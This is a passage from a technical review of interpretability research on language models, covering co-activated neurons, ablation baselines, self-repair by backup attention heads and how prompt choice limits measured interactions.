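| Relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Results were weaker on other tasks. Success rates for translation ranged from 64% to 98%. For changing verb forms, such as forming the past tense, they ranged from 19% to 48%. Removing groups for country facts left accuracy at 93% or higher on every task, including for countries and relations other than those removed. Removing groups for verbs lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73%.

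These experiments show that units with correlated activations can jointly control an answer. They don't show that the units are redundant, because Deng and colleagues did not compare the damage from ablating them together with the sum of the damage from ablating each one separately. Ablating a whole group also changes more of the model's state than ablating one unit, which could explain its larger effect.

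Two units can also easily have a high correlation within a short prompt. If both are active only on the word "China" in that prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, however differently they behave in other text. Units in neighbouring layers may also represent the same signal at two points in the model, since the residual stream carries information forward.

Components can also be active together without doing useful work together. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped attention heads (the units that move information between positions) by whether their attention was sharply focused on the same inputs. In all four tests on two ordinary language models, removing the chosen group did more damage than removing random heads. In one test, accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%.

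In a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLP parts on each token, removing the 22 chosen heads improved the predictions, although the grouping was three standard deviations stronger than chance. Xu points out that components may be active together because they serve one function, because the same earlier signal drives them, or because they add a similar bias that the rest of the model cancels.

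Activity statistics can also mislead when they are meant to measure redundancy directly. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranked attention heads by how redundant their activity was, then added noise to the most redundant ones. This did less damage than adding noise to random heads, which the paper takes as a sign that redundancy provides robustness. That argument applies to losing one copy, but if the group contained every copy of something useful, adding noise to all of them should have done serious damage. The heads may instead have backups outside the group, or they may matter little.

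### Compensation after a removal

So far, a backup has meant a neuron that already contributes when the model is intact. Later parts of a model can also change their output to compensate for a removal, which is known as self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer could cause a later layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across much of the training text, though it was usually incomplete and noisy. Part of it came from a small set of "erasure" neurons, which cancel what earlier components write and so have less to cancel when an earlier output is missing.

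Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, can make a neuron look unimportant or appear to have a partner. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a well-known case in GPT2-small, where three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing these heads lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads increased their contribution. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

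Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless component in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no activation correlation could distinguish the two. Their method therefore measures how much a component's effect grows once the main components are ablated. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model's gradients and single-component effects.

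Ranking heads by co-activation did nearly as well, at 93%. These backups were already contributing somewhat before the removal, which may be why activity could identify them. But at 93%, about nine of the 133 other heads still rank above a typical backup. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and the top eight by co-activation, the lead differed by 1.79 from the result with the documented backups. The difference was smaller with their own method's top eight (0.99) and even with eight random heads (1.24), so a good overall ranking by co-activation did not produce a good shortlist.

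A researcher can tell self-repair from ordinary redundancy by holding later components at their values from the intact model. Gong and colleagues froze the backups this way after removing the three main heads, and the lead fell by a further 0.57. In a separate test, they fixed the normalisation layers' divisors, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling explains little of it.

Ablation does not always reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found and removed the connections that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then repeated the search on what remained. It found no strong, compact replacement, although the search could have missed a larger or more scattered one.

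### Order, baseline and prompts

Neurons in the same layer work in parallel, but a neuron in an earlier layer can drive one in a later layer. If the later neuron only passes on the earlier one's signal, removing either does the same damage as removing both, so the interaction is negative. Neither can replace the other, even though their activations may be almost perfectly correlated. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the measured effect of a single component can include interactions with other components, so that effect may change with the prompt.

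The result can also depend on the value that replaces an activation. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. The correct answer's lead fell by 27%. Replacing the same activations with their average, or with values from other questions, had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were typically about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 between questions, so the model depended on their constant signal but got no detectable information from them about the particular city.

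Activation correlation ignores this constant part, so it is best paired with mean ablation, which leaves that part in place. Shilov and colleagues used only zero ablation, so some of the damage they measured may come from removing the constant part. Li and Subramani (2026) reached the same main conclusions with zero and mean ablation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

Like a correlation, an interaction holds only for the inputs used to measure it. Li and Subramani selected the most influential 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples per task, in five models. Removing the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples harmed that task more than removing another task's neurons did, but these recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's selection. Most neurons that matter for one example therefore don't matter for most others, and two neurons that back each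 other up on one prompt may not be influential on another.

Shilov and colleagues selected their 100 prompts because the "an" community passed its tests on them, and they intervened only at the last token, so the interaction of 0.57 to 0.59 applies to those conditions. An average over ordinary text could hide it, just as average loss can hide damage to a rare feature.
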